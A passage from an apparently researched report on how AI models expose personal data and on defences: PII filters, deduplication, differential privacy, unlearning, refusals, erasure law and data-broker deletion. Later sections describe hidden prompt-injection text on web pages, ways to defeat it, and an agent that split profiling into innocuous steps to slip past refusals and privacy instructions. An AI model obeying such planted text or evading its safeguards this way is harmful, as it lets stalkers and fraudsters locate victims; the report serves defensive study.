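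That last limitation particularly affects cases involving memory. Someone who relies on a downloaded model's memory to avoid leaving a record of his searches also leaves nothing for an AI company to find. Even when a conversation comes to light, the answer does not show where the model got a fact. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence against memory than it first appears. Cases with a clear source are better evidence, because they show that attackers have other ways to get the information they need.

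It is also hard to know what would have happened without the model. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth to try to assess "uplift", its term for how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it. Its estimates cover everything the model contributed, which in these cases was mostly programming and hacking. PimEyes and FastPeopleSearch both date from 2017, so a patient person could have done by hand what the students automated. Nobody knows whether the man in Pennsylvania would have stalked fewer women if ChatGPT had discouraged him.

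### Official figures for 2025

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 1,008,597 complaints with the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) contained AI-related information, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The FBI did not record AI involvement in earlier years, so the figures do not show a trend.

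| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |

The shares probably reflect how easily victims notice AI more than how often criminals use it. Phishing has the lowest share, although models can write and personalise phishing emails for a few cents each. A recipient cannot tell that a model wrote a well-phrased email, but may realise that a video of a celebrity recommending an investment was fake. The FBI says that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved.

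Some complaints could overstate AI's role. A victim might mention AI because a fraudulent investment scheme claimed to use it for trading, even if the criminals used none. Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-related losses, so such mistakes could affect the total considerably. However, many victims never complain. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the reported losses are probably only a fraction of the true amount.

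Financial losses are a particularly poor measure of harassment. The 763 complaints about harassment and stalking made up 3.4% of AI-related complaints but less than 0.2% of the losses. These statistics may record no loss for a woman who has to move house because a stalker has her address.

The FBI's categories don't separate tailored messages from generic ones, or facts that a model memorized from facts that a criminal bought. Adding a question about this to the complaint form would help only a little, because victims rarely know how a stranger found out about them.

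## Removing personal data from training sets and from trained models

In most of the reported cases, the personal facts came from the web or from stolen records, so changing what a model had memorized would have prevented little of the harm. Developers still have reasons to limit how much personal data models memorize. They can try masking personal details before training, deleting duplicate text, using a training method that limits the influence of any one document, or altering a trained model to remove what it has memorized.

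### Finding and masking personal details

Masking replaces a personal detail, such as a phone number, with a label for its type. The model then learns where a phone number appeared, but not the number itself.

The simplest detectors search for patterns, such as ten digits grouped like a phone number. This works fairly well for email addresses but badly for phone numbers, because many other numbers have the same format. Subramani and colleagues found 16.4 million candidate email addresses in the Pile and estimate that 12.6 million were real. Of 1.28 million candidate phone numbers, they estimate that only 278,000 were real. A developer who masked every candidate phone number would mask three or four other numbers for each real one.

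A detector's recall is the share of personal details it finds, and its precision is the share of what it masks that is personal. Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, combines pattern matching with software that recognises names. In tests reported in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, its precision and recall were 100% for email addresses but only 52–62% for locations. It caught every personal date, but only 13% of what it masked as dates and times was personal.

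Masking too much damages the training data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that general-purpose tools mistake mathematical notation for personal identifiers. Large language models given information about the mathematical context made up to 90% fewer of these mistakes and missed about as few real identifiers as the general-purpose tools did. But running a large model over trillions of words would cost far more than running a small detector.

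In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model trained to label personal details in text. It uses the words on both sides of a detail to decide whether to mask it. OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall on a set of invented multilingual texts. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 datasets and found much more uneven results.

| Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
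| Invented multilingual text, OpenAI's test | 94% | 98% |
| Invented multilingual text, Uppala's test | 86% | 85% |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% |
| Medical questions | 32% | 82% |

The top two rows differ partly because OpenAI counted individual tokens, while Uppala required the filter to mark the exact start and end of each detail. The low precision on medical questions is partly misleading. According to OpenAI's model card (2026), that dataset labels only details about the person asking, so masking anyone else's name counts as a mistake.

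The filter also depends heavily on clues in the preceding text. In OpenAI's tests on short invented sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number" came first, and 32% when the number stood alone. For addresses, which matter most to a stalker, it found 41% after a clue and 21% without one.

Accuracy scores also depend on how the test defines personal data. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) used a language model to relabel two standard test sets under stricter definitions. One set had labelled the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. For five types of identifier in that set, including passport and credit card numbers, 59–86% of the labelled examples no longer qualified. When two other language models checked a sample of the disputed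 examples, they agreed with the new labels only about 70% of the time.

A filter with 98% recall would still miss about 250,000 of the email addresses in the Pile, a small training set by current standards. If each mention of a name independently has a 98% chance of removal, the filter would have a 94% chance of removing all three mentions of Hanna Brandt, but only a 36% chance of removing every mention of someone named fifty times.

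That calculation is too simple because it treats each miss as independent. OpenAI lists uncommon names and regional naming conventions among the filter's weaknesses, and if the filter misses an unusual surname once, it will probably miss it again. People with unusual names may therefore get the least protection, even though they are the easiest to tell apart.

### A masked page that still identifies someone

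Suppose the choir's newsletter contains this notice:

"Our treasurer Hanna Brandt, who keeps the books at the Lindenhof veterinary practice, is collecting this year's fees. Ring her on 0555 010 234."

A filter that works perfectly on names and phone numbers would turn it into this:

"Our treasurer NAME, who keeps the books at the Lindenhof veterinary practice, is collecting this year's fees. Ring her on PHONE NUMBER."

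The town has 20,000 people, but the practice may have only a dozen staff and one bookkeeper, and the choir has only one treasurer. Either role is enough to identify Hanna, and the practice's staff page lists her name. A fraudster who reads the masked notice also learns that people are about to pay her money.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no category for a person's employer, job or role in a club. OpenAI says the filter often keeps such context by design, and warns that it does not guarantee anonymity. Interviews with professionals that Anthropic published without names had the same weakness, since agents could link some of the interviews to particular people.

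Masking protects Hanna better against a model trained on the notice than against a person who reads it. The model could learn that the practice's bookkeeper collects the choir's fees, but it would not learn from the masked notice that the bookkeeper is Hanna Brandt. This helps protect her from a fraudster who starts with her name, but it helps less if the training data also included the staff page with her name intact, because the model could then connect her name to her job and her job to the choir.

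### What developers say they filter

OpenAI (2025) says that before training it excludes websites that mainly collect personal data, removes duplicate content, and masks personal details with its own tool. Excluding whole websites may matter most for home addresses, since people-search sites publish so many.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" but gives no method or error rate. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges that some personal information may remain. OpenAI also says that models may use personal information to learn how names and addresses work in language, so complete removal is not its aim.

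Anthropic says its training material incidentally includes names, contact information and biographical details. Its notice on model training mentions removing duplicates but not masking personal data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company removes illegal content but does not mention filtering personal data. Anthropic may do more than these documents describe.

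### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text far more often than text that appears once in the training set, so deleting extra copies should reduce leakage. If three websites carry the same choir newsletter, a developer can keep one copy and lose almost nothing of value.

Removing duplicates does not remove different pages about the same person, such as Hanna's staff page and her newsletters, or ten newspaper articles about one crime victim. Earlier experiments found that varied wording helps a model answer questions about a fact, while identical copies mainly help it recite the text. Removing duplicates therefore does more to prevent recitation than to prevent the recall a fraudster could use by asking about someone by name.

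Developers may also reintroduce repeated text. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google favoured some sources over others when choosing the training text for one of its models. A single document could appear up to seven times, though for most sources the number was fewer than three.

Models can also leak text that appears only once in their training data. In an experiment reported in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025), each email address occurred exactly once in the data used for further training, and the models still reproduced some of them.

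### How one person's data affects another's

Borkar and colleagues studied what happens to everyone else when a developer adds or removes some people's data. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text with email addresses from the Enron collection inserted. They had checked that the original model did not already produce these addresses. After training, they gave the model 25,000 short snippets of ordinary web text to continue and counted the real addresses in its output.

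The researchers repeated the training with ten datasets, ranging from a tenth of the addresses to all of them. Each larger dataset included all the addresses in the smaller ones, so the researchers could follow the same people throughout. They generated text both by sampling and by always choosing the most likely token.

| Share of addresses in training | From the first tenth, by sampling | From the first tenth, likeliest token | From the whole training set, by sampling |
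|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 57 |
| 100% | 39 | 4 | 283 |

When everyone else's addresses were added to the data, the number of leaked addresses belonging to people in the first tenth rose from 5 to 39, even though those people had added nothing. The paper's headline figure of about 7.5 times comes from this increase. The pattern is more reliable than the exact ratio, which starts from only five addresses. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding other people's addresses increased leakage of those already there.

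The increase almost disappears when the model always chooses the most likely token. A possible reason is that a model trained on text full of email addresses writes more of them, so it has more chances to produce a real one. If so, an attacker would also have more false addresses to sort through.

The researchers also saved copies of a model during training and found that some addresses leaked only after the model had trained on other text. They call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. Names that resembled the address usually triggered it. When the researchers removed text with overlapping names and repeated that stage of training, only 10 of the 177 addresses that had become extractable this way could still be extracted. Training on text about other people called Brandt could therefore make a model leak Hanna's address,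 even if an earlier test had found no leak.

Removing data had side effects too. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address the model had produced from the training data, retrained from the original model, and gave the new model the same snippets. It no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that had not leaked before. The researchers repeated the process four times before no new addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

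Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data can leak different addresses. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained five new models without deleting anything. These exposed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The original model had also assigned high probabilities to the newly exposed addresses, which suggests that they were already close to leaking.

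When generating the most likely token at each step, the model trained on all the addresses produced only 24 of them, and nobody asked it about a particular person. The experiment also used further training on a small dataset rather than a large model's initial training, where the effect could be weaker or stronger. Still, a developer who deletes one person's data and then tests only for that person could miss a new leak about somebody else.

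### Differential privacy

Masking personal data and removing duplicates both depend on finding the right text. Differential privacy limits the influence of every training record on the model, so the developer does not have to know which records are sensitive.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one record. M is the training process, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

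P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller epsilon (ε) is, the less one record can change the result. Delta (δ) is an allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and developers usually make it tiny.

Suppose Hanna's phone number appears in one record, and a model trained without that record would have a one in a million chance of producing the number in response to some prompt. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including the record could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. This is strong protection for a number that is hard to guess.

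The guarantee is weaker for facts a model might guess. If a model trained without the record would name Hanna's job correctly 10% of the time, the same formula allows up to 74% for a model trained with it. These are upper limits, and the real effect may be much smaller.

To limit what a model learns from any single example, the training software calculates how each example would change the model's weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes from a large batch of examples and adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns shared by many examples, but the noise mostly hides details that appear in only one.

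The protection weakens when a person appears in several records. Removing one record can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all k of a person's records can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The table continues the phone number example with ε = 2.

| Records containing the number | Largest factor | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
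| 3 | 403 | 403 in a million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | no useful limit |

To protect Hanna and not just one page about her, a developer would have to treat everything written about her as a single record. The developer would have to identify which of the trillions of words in the training data concern her, including posts under her pseudonym. Protecting private individuals this way would require a detailed index of them.

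### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to train a whole language model with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models. Sinha and colleagues report a privacy guarantee with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A record in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. The training software could split a long document across several sequences, and it counted each copy of a repeated document separately. A newsletter that appeared seven times would fall in the last row of the table above, so the formula gives no useful limit even for that one document.

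In practice, VaultGemma leaked much less than the guarantee allows. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches (differing by up to 10%). Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. With no matches in about a million samples, VaultGemma's true rate of memorisation for text of this kind is probably below 3 in a million.

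However, the test checks only whether the model recites training text, not whether it can answer a question about a named person. The loss of general knowledge suggests it would rarely be able to. Google compared VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Percentage correct | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
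| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Some of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from the newer model's other improvements. But the large fall in general knowledge is expected with differential privacy, because the noise that hides Hanna's job also hides the year of a minor battle. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

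Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private models make more false statements, rather than simply saying less about what they have failed to learn. When VaultGemma, one such model, wrote articles on scientific topics, an automated check supported 39.5% of its claims, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training mixture but about twice as many parameters.

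The researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts in 15 passes through the data. Without added noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances in each pass, and with ε of 13 or lower, it learned nothing even at 60. These thresholds do not apply to VaultGemma, which used batches of about 518,000 sequences and learned some facts at ε = 2. Larger batches help because the shared signal grows faster than the required noise.

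Removing a private individual's data would probably lead a model to reveal fewer true details about them and make up more false ones. A phisher would gain little from the false details, but they could hurt someone in the position of the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer.

Some developers apply differential privacy only when they train an existing model further on sensitive data. This protects the new data but not any data the model memorised earlier.

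### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, without the expense of training a new one. A common method adjusts the weights to make this total as large as possible:

average error on the data to forget + λ × average similarity to the original model on the data to keep

λ (lambda) sets the balance between forgetting the targeted data and keeping useful knowledge. If it is too low, the model forgets useful things too, and if it is too high, the model forgets too little. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know". Still others change only the prompts or how the system picks its words, not the weights, so the facts stay in the model.

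The simplest test of unlearning is to ask the model for the deleted fact, but a model that fails to answer may still contain the information. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested 19 unlearning methods by checking whether the facts came back when the prompt included examples, and whether they came back after some further training. The facts were personal details from the Enron emails and the birthplaces and birth dates of invented authors.

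Most of the methods mainly changed the model's last layers, the final stages of its calculation, and further training could easily restore the data. Chen and colleagues designed two improvements that reached deeper into the model or chose the data to forget more carefully. Even with these, further training recovered about 30–32% of the facts.

They also found that forgetting spread from one person's data to another's in ways that did not follow real relationships. Who had emailed whom was almost unrelated to what the model forgot (a correlation of −0.04). How similarly two people's details affected the weights in training was a better predictor (0.73). A developer therefore cannot easily predict who else a deletion will affect.

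Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then tested five methods for removing some of this data. After one method, the model gave nonsense when asked for a deleted postcode, but with full access to the model, the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the deleted postcodes. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that information about data targeted for removal could still be read from a model's internal calculations.

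These results matter most for models that anyone can download, because someone who can only chat with a company's model cannot inspect its weights. But some companies let customers train their models further. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, training on harmless trivia made real email addresses easier to extract, so a developer might also bring back a hidden fact by accident during an ordinary update.

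Models can also work out deleted facts from related ones, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found that they could often do so. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Hanna works for a vet, but the model retains the facts that she is her choir's treasurer and that the choir's treasurer keeps the vet's books. The model can then infer where she works. Deleting all such connections would make the removal more thorough, but the developer would first have to find them.

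*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. After unlearning, the researchers could still recover people's gender in 100% of cases and nationality in 83%, compared with 31% for identity numbers and 32% for addresses. Much of this difference may come from guessing. They recovered medication in 99% of cases, but 41 of the 60 people took none, so guessing "none" would be right for most of them.

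The direction of a question also affected what the models revealed. After one unlearning method, the three models tested revealed a link between two pieces of information in 4–40% of cases when asked in one direction, and in 60–100% when asked in reverse. A model could therefore pass a test made up only of questions like "What is Hanna Brandt's job?" and still answer "Who keeps the books at the Lindenhof practice?"

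### Less leakage and less harm

None of the studies cited here on these four methods measured an effect on phishing, harassment or persuasion. The masking studies counted the details that a detector found or missed. The experiments on duplicates, differential privacy and unlearning measured what a model output or how well it still performed, but did not test what someone with a search tool could do to a target using the changed model.

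Greatly reducing leakage might prevent very few successful attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster sends phishing emails to 10,000 private individuals, and the model has memorized a useful fact about 3% of them. If a web search would supply the same fact for nine in ten of those people, the fraudster needs the model for only 30. If the fact raises each person's chance of clicking by 5 percentage points, removing it from the model prevents one or two clicks, even if a leakage test shows that the removal was completely successful. Czybik and colleagues' experiment also suggests a small effect, since its emails relied on facts from web pages.

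For harassment, leakage is a better guide to harm, because disclosing a home address is dangerous in itself. Removing an address could protect someone if search cannot find it, but would do much less if a people-search website lists it.

For persuasion, even masking people's chatbot conversations before training on them would not stop a company from using the originals to choose advertisements.

Masking personal details might prevent more harm outside training than in it. OpenAI also recommends its filter for text that a company is about to store or index. If the veterinary practice masked the names and account numbers in its correspondence, a thief who stole a copy would learn less. But the practice needs those details to pay its bills, so it could mask only the copies it keeps for other purposes.

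The four-group experiment described earlier would measure the effect on phishing directly, but it would need tens of thousands of recipients. A cheaper experiment would give the same search tool to two copies of a model, one of which lacks the facts about a group of consenting volunteers. Both copies would write emails without sending them, and the volunteers would count how many personal details each email got right. If the two copies got the same number right, the facts in the weights would have added nothing to the personalisation.

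## Refusals, erasure rights and limits on what search can find

Other protections can work even if personal facts remain in a model's weights. A developer can train its chatbot to refuse requests for personal details, people can use the law to have data about themselves erased or corrected, and websites can delete or disguise details that a search would find. These measures deter some casual misuse of chatbots and make some facts harder to find, but they do very little against a criminal who already has stolen records.

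### What chatbots refuse

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists mass surveillance and targeted manipulation among the uses the company opposes. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that a model should never give detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy. These principles are hard to apply to ordinary requests because people with different intentions could type the same words. Someone who asks where a particular woman lives may be an old school friend or a man whose messages she has stopped answering.

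Grok refused only one of Futurism's short, direct requests for private individuals' addresses, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar ones. *Profiling for Pennies* recorded how often models refused to profile its 30 computer scientists when the researchers used the models in different ways. The last column covers IcebergExplorer, the researchers' own agent.

| Model | No search | Search | Deep research feature | IcebergExplorer |
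|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | not tested | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The researchers counted any run in which a model declined to answer as a refusal, so the first column may include replies such as "I have no information about this person". The drop to 0% with search therefore may not mean that search made the models less careful.

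Gemini's refusals depended on how it was used. It refused all 30 requests through its deep research feature but only one of 30 when it ran inside the agent IcebergExplorer. The agent has the model write search queries, score extracts, pull facts from a page and merge them into a list, rather than requesting a whole profile at once, so each step looks like ordinary office work. The researchers also added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that told the models to refuse privacy-related tasks. In hundreds of trials at each of four stages, only GPT-4o refused, in about 7% of trials at one stage.

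Wen and Li had more success with a similar instruction. They chose 143 of their synthetic interviews, each of which at least one model had already solved, and asked 12 set-ups to name the speakers with and without a system prompt against re-identification. On average, the instruction cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the effect varied greatly.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
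|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning | 95.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |

The instruction probably worked better here because the request openly asked for a person's identity, whereas IcebergExplorer's separate steps conceal the goal. Wen and Li also split the task into steps that concealed the goal when they studied Anthropic's real interviews. In one of their methods, they never asked for a name, to avoid refusals. They asked what kinds of public work someone in the speaker's profession produces, extracted descriptions of such work from the interview, and then searched for matching publications.

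A model that withholds a name may still reveal who the person is. In the 1,716 runs with the privacy instruction, the 12 set-ups withheld the name 989 times. In 58% of those 989 runs, the answer still described the speaker in detail. One answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, named two institutions and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship, which is enough for anyone to find the person with a search engine. In 37% of the 989 runs, the name had already appeared in the search results, so a user who could read the agent's search log would see it.

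Someone who runs a downloaded model can get around all of these refusals. Kimi K3 identified far fewer people when Wen and Li told it to protect privacy, but a fraudster running his own copy would leave that instruction out. He could also train the model further to remove refusals its developer had built in. He would lose little by avoiding commercial models, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, another open-weight model, were among the five best set-ups at identifying speakers.

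### Erasure and correction under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, to have mistakes corrected and, under certain conditions, to have it erased. If Hanna asks the choir to remove her from an old newsletter, the choir can edit the file, but if she asks the developer of a language model to erase her data, the developer may reply that the model contains no personal data.

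The EDPB's December 2024 opinion set out a test for such claims. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The developer has to provide evidence that the model passes, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

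A large model may have trouble passing this test. If an attacker had only a one in a million chance of extracting any given person's data, a model trained on text about 200 million people would still expose about 200 of them. The test is probably harder for models with downloadable weights, because an attacker can train them further. Zhang and Mireshghallah showed that such training can make memorised data easier to extract, and a regulator might well decide that attackers are likely to use it.

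A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR then applies to the model itself, and the developer needs a legal basis for using the data. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* notes that the EDPB accepts "legitimate interest" as a basis for training if the developer has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and shows that the affected people's rights do not outweigh it.

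Fulfilling an erasure request is difficult even when the developer agrees to it. Unlearning often leaves traces of the data in the model. Filtering out every answer about "Hanna Brandt" is easier, but it would also block answers about everyone else with that name, and someone could get around the filter by asking about her job instead of her name. Correction can be even harder. When ChatGPT generated a false claim that a Norwegian man was a murderer, OpenAI had no false record to correct. In its complaint on his behalf, noyb asks regulators to apply a law written with stored records in mind to statements that a model may generate once and never repeat.

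### Whether the law should look at weights or answers

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, opposes treating a model's weights as stored personal data. Its paper *LLMs Are Not Databases* argues that weights hold probabilities for sequences of words rather than records of people, and that harm occurs only when a model's output discloses something. The paper concludes that the law should regulate disclosure and misuse. ICLE leaves aside whether developers may lawfully train on personal data.

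ICLE bases its case on American law, where the main federal privacy statutes cover particular businesses, such as healthcare providers, credit bureaus and video services, and regulate how they handle identifiable information. None of these statutes treats a model's weights as personal records. California's law is broader, but it also regulates business practices. ICLE warns that if regulators treated every statement a model generates about a person, even an invented one, as a leaked record, developers would suppress useful abilities to avoid liability.

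The brief also argues that memorisation is rare. It reports that leading models reproduced about 1–4% of sampled passages word for word in recent tests. It also cites the 2021 extraction of training data from GPT-2, in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues confirmed 604 memorised passages among more than 600,000 outputs, and calls this a rate of about 0.1%. That rate is misleading because the researchers checked only 1,800 outputs, chosen as the most likely to contain memorised text, and found it in about a third of them. We don't know how many of the unchecked outputs also contained memorised text.

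Tests of word-for-word copying also miss facts that a model can state in other words. ICLE acknowledges that a model can harm someone's privacy without reciting any training text. But the evidence from extraction studies is consistent with its claim that models are unlikely to reproduce one-off information about private individuals.

For the harms considered here, a rule about what a chatbot may disclose has a clear advantage over erasure, because it can apply wherever the facts came from. Grok almost certainly found people's home addresses through web search, so erasing those addresses from its weights would have changed little. A ban on disclosing private individuals' home addresses would have covered its answers. Existing American law is a poor substitute, because a chatbot that gives an address to a stalker does not usually belong to a regulated industry.

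Rules about what a model may say are weakest for downloaded models. If a stalker runs one at home, only he sees what it discloses, and the developer cannot prevent it. The EDPB's test can apply before a developer releases the weights, but it does not measure what the weights reveal beyond what a search would find. A model could fail for recalling facts from a public staff page, even though a model that passed could find the same page within seconds.

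### Data brokers and California's deletion platform

People-search websites and data brokers supply many of the addresses that search finds, so deleting their records could protect people whichever model an attacker uses. California has gone furthest among American states. Under its Delete Act of 2023, residents can use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data, through a state website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The site opened in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1, according to the California Governor's Office (2026).

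*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state privacy agency CalPrivacy, explains how DROP matches residents to brokers' records. DROP turns each resident's details into hashes, codes that are hard to turn back into the original text. More than 600 brokers download the codes and compare them with their own records. Identical details produce identical codes, but an old surname or a different phone number produces a code that doesn't match. Residents can improve their chances of a match by adding optional details, such as their car's identification number.

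Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP is now live* (2026) explains that brokers have 45 days to delete a matching record, stop selling it or report that they have no match. They must also check the platform for new requests at least every 45 days, so a resident who signs up just after a check could wait about 90 days, a long time for someone hiding from a stalker. The repeated checks matter because brokers keep collecting data and could otherwise reacquire a deleted address.

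The platform had 242,000 sign-ups in its first eight weeks, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026), and more than 500,000 by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is little more than 1% of the state's population. Brokers that miss the deadline face fines of $200 per request per day, according to HeySoCal's *One request to delete your data from every registered data broker* (2026). A broker that ignored 500,000 valid requests could owe $100 million for each day of delay.

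The number of sign-ups does not measure how many addresses have disappeared from the web. The agency plans to review what brokers did in the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). Independent audits will not begin until 2028. A useful test would be to search for volunteers' addresses before and after their deletion requests, using both an ordinary search engine and an agent such as Grok.

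The platform has several gaps. A resident's request never reaches brokers that fail to register, which is why the agency has focused some of its enforcement on them. A reply of "record not found" may mean only that the details didn't match. ICLE notes that California's main privacy law excludes some publicly available information, so brokers may be able to keep facts taken from public records. Most Americans outside California have no comparable service, and Hanna could not use this one because she does not live there.

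Individual cases suggest that private opt-outs can also protect people unevenly. Opting out of PimEyes protected a reporter from the students' smart-glasses system, but paid removal services did not stop Grok from publishing the performer's legal name.

Deleting a post may not stop AI search from showing what it contained. *Profiling for Pennies* describes social media platforms whose AI search features continued to show information from posts users had deleted, including phone numbers. The researchers reported the problem to the platforms, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

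### Disguising details on a web page

Some people want readers to be able to contact them but don't want programs to collect their details. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to achieve this on 100 invented personal web pages. They measured how often GPT-4 and an older method, which looks for text in the form of an email address, extracted the correct address.

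| Protection | Pattern search | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| "AT" and "DOT" instead of symbols | 0% | 98% |
| Address behind a "Contact me" link | 100% | 99% |
| Placeholder such as "my last name" | 0% | 81% |
| Picture of the address | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden instruction with a false address | 99% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction and placeholder | 0% | 0% |

Common ways of disguising an email address work against simple programs but not against a language model that can interpret them as a person would. About a third of the professors in the study wrote their addresses on real web pages with words in place of symbols, and GPT-4 extracted 97% of these correctly.

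The hidden instruction exploits the fact that language models may obey commands in the text they read. Liu and colleagues placed a sentence next to the real address, telling the model to ignore that address and use a false one. They matched the sentence's colour to the background so that human visitors would not notice it.

An attacker who expects the hidden sentence can often get around it. In tests on an older Google model, the best countermeasure put a random string of characters around the page's text to help the model separate data from instructions. It recovered 48% of the protected email addresses. Liu and colleagues consider such attacks insufficient, but half would be enough for an attacker who collects addresses by the thousand. He could also give the model a screenshot, which would not show the hidden sentence.

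*Profiling for Pennies* later tested the technique against IcebergExplorer with four newer models, and it worked in at most 0.23% of trials. The newer models may be better at ignoring such commands, and the agent's narrowly defined steps probably helped. The technique could also mislead some human visitors, such as a blind client whose screen reader reads out the false address.

Other disguises protect people whose words are published without their names. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in their 143 interviews, but at least one of the AI set-ups they tested still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Replacing the speaker's identifying attributes with plausible false ones cut average accuracy at identifying speakers from 75.1% to 34.2%, while changing less than 1% of the characters. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription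 errors. False details also make an interview less useful to honest researchers and could point to an innocent person.

Employers and clubs control their pages, so they can do more than the people they write about. *Profiling for Pennies* recommends that they use initials where a full name is unnecessary, avoid linking a person's accounts, and remove hidden data from files. Of the 49 images its agent collected, seven still contained such data, in some cases including a location. The veterinary practice could list a general address for invoices and leave Hanna's name off its staff page. A fraudster could still write to that address, but he could not learn the recipient's name from the page.

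### Which attackers these measures stop

| Measure | Casual user of a commercial chatbot | Scammer with an open model and search | Criminal with stolen records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Stop many direct requests | No effect | Hinder work on commercial models |
| Erasure from a model's weights | Little effect if search finds the fact | Little effect if search finds the fact | No effect |
| Deletion by data brokers | Leaves fewer addresses to find | Leaves fewer addresses to find | No effect on records already stolen |
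| Disguised details on web pages | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |

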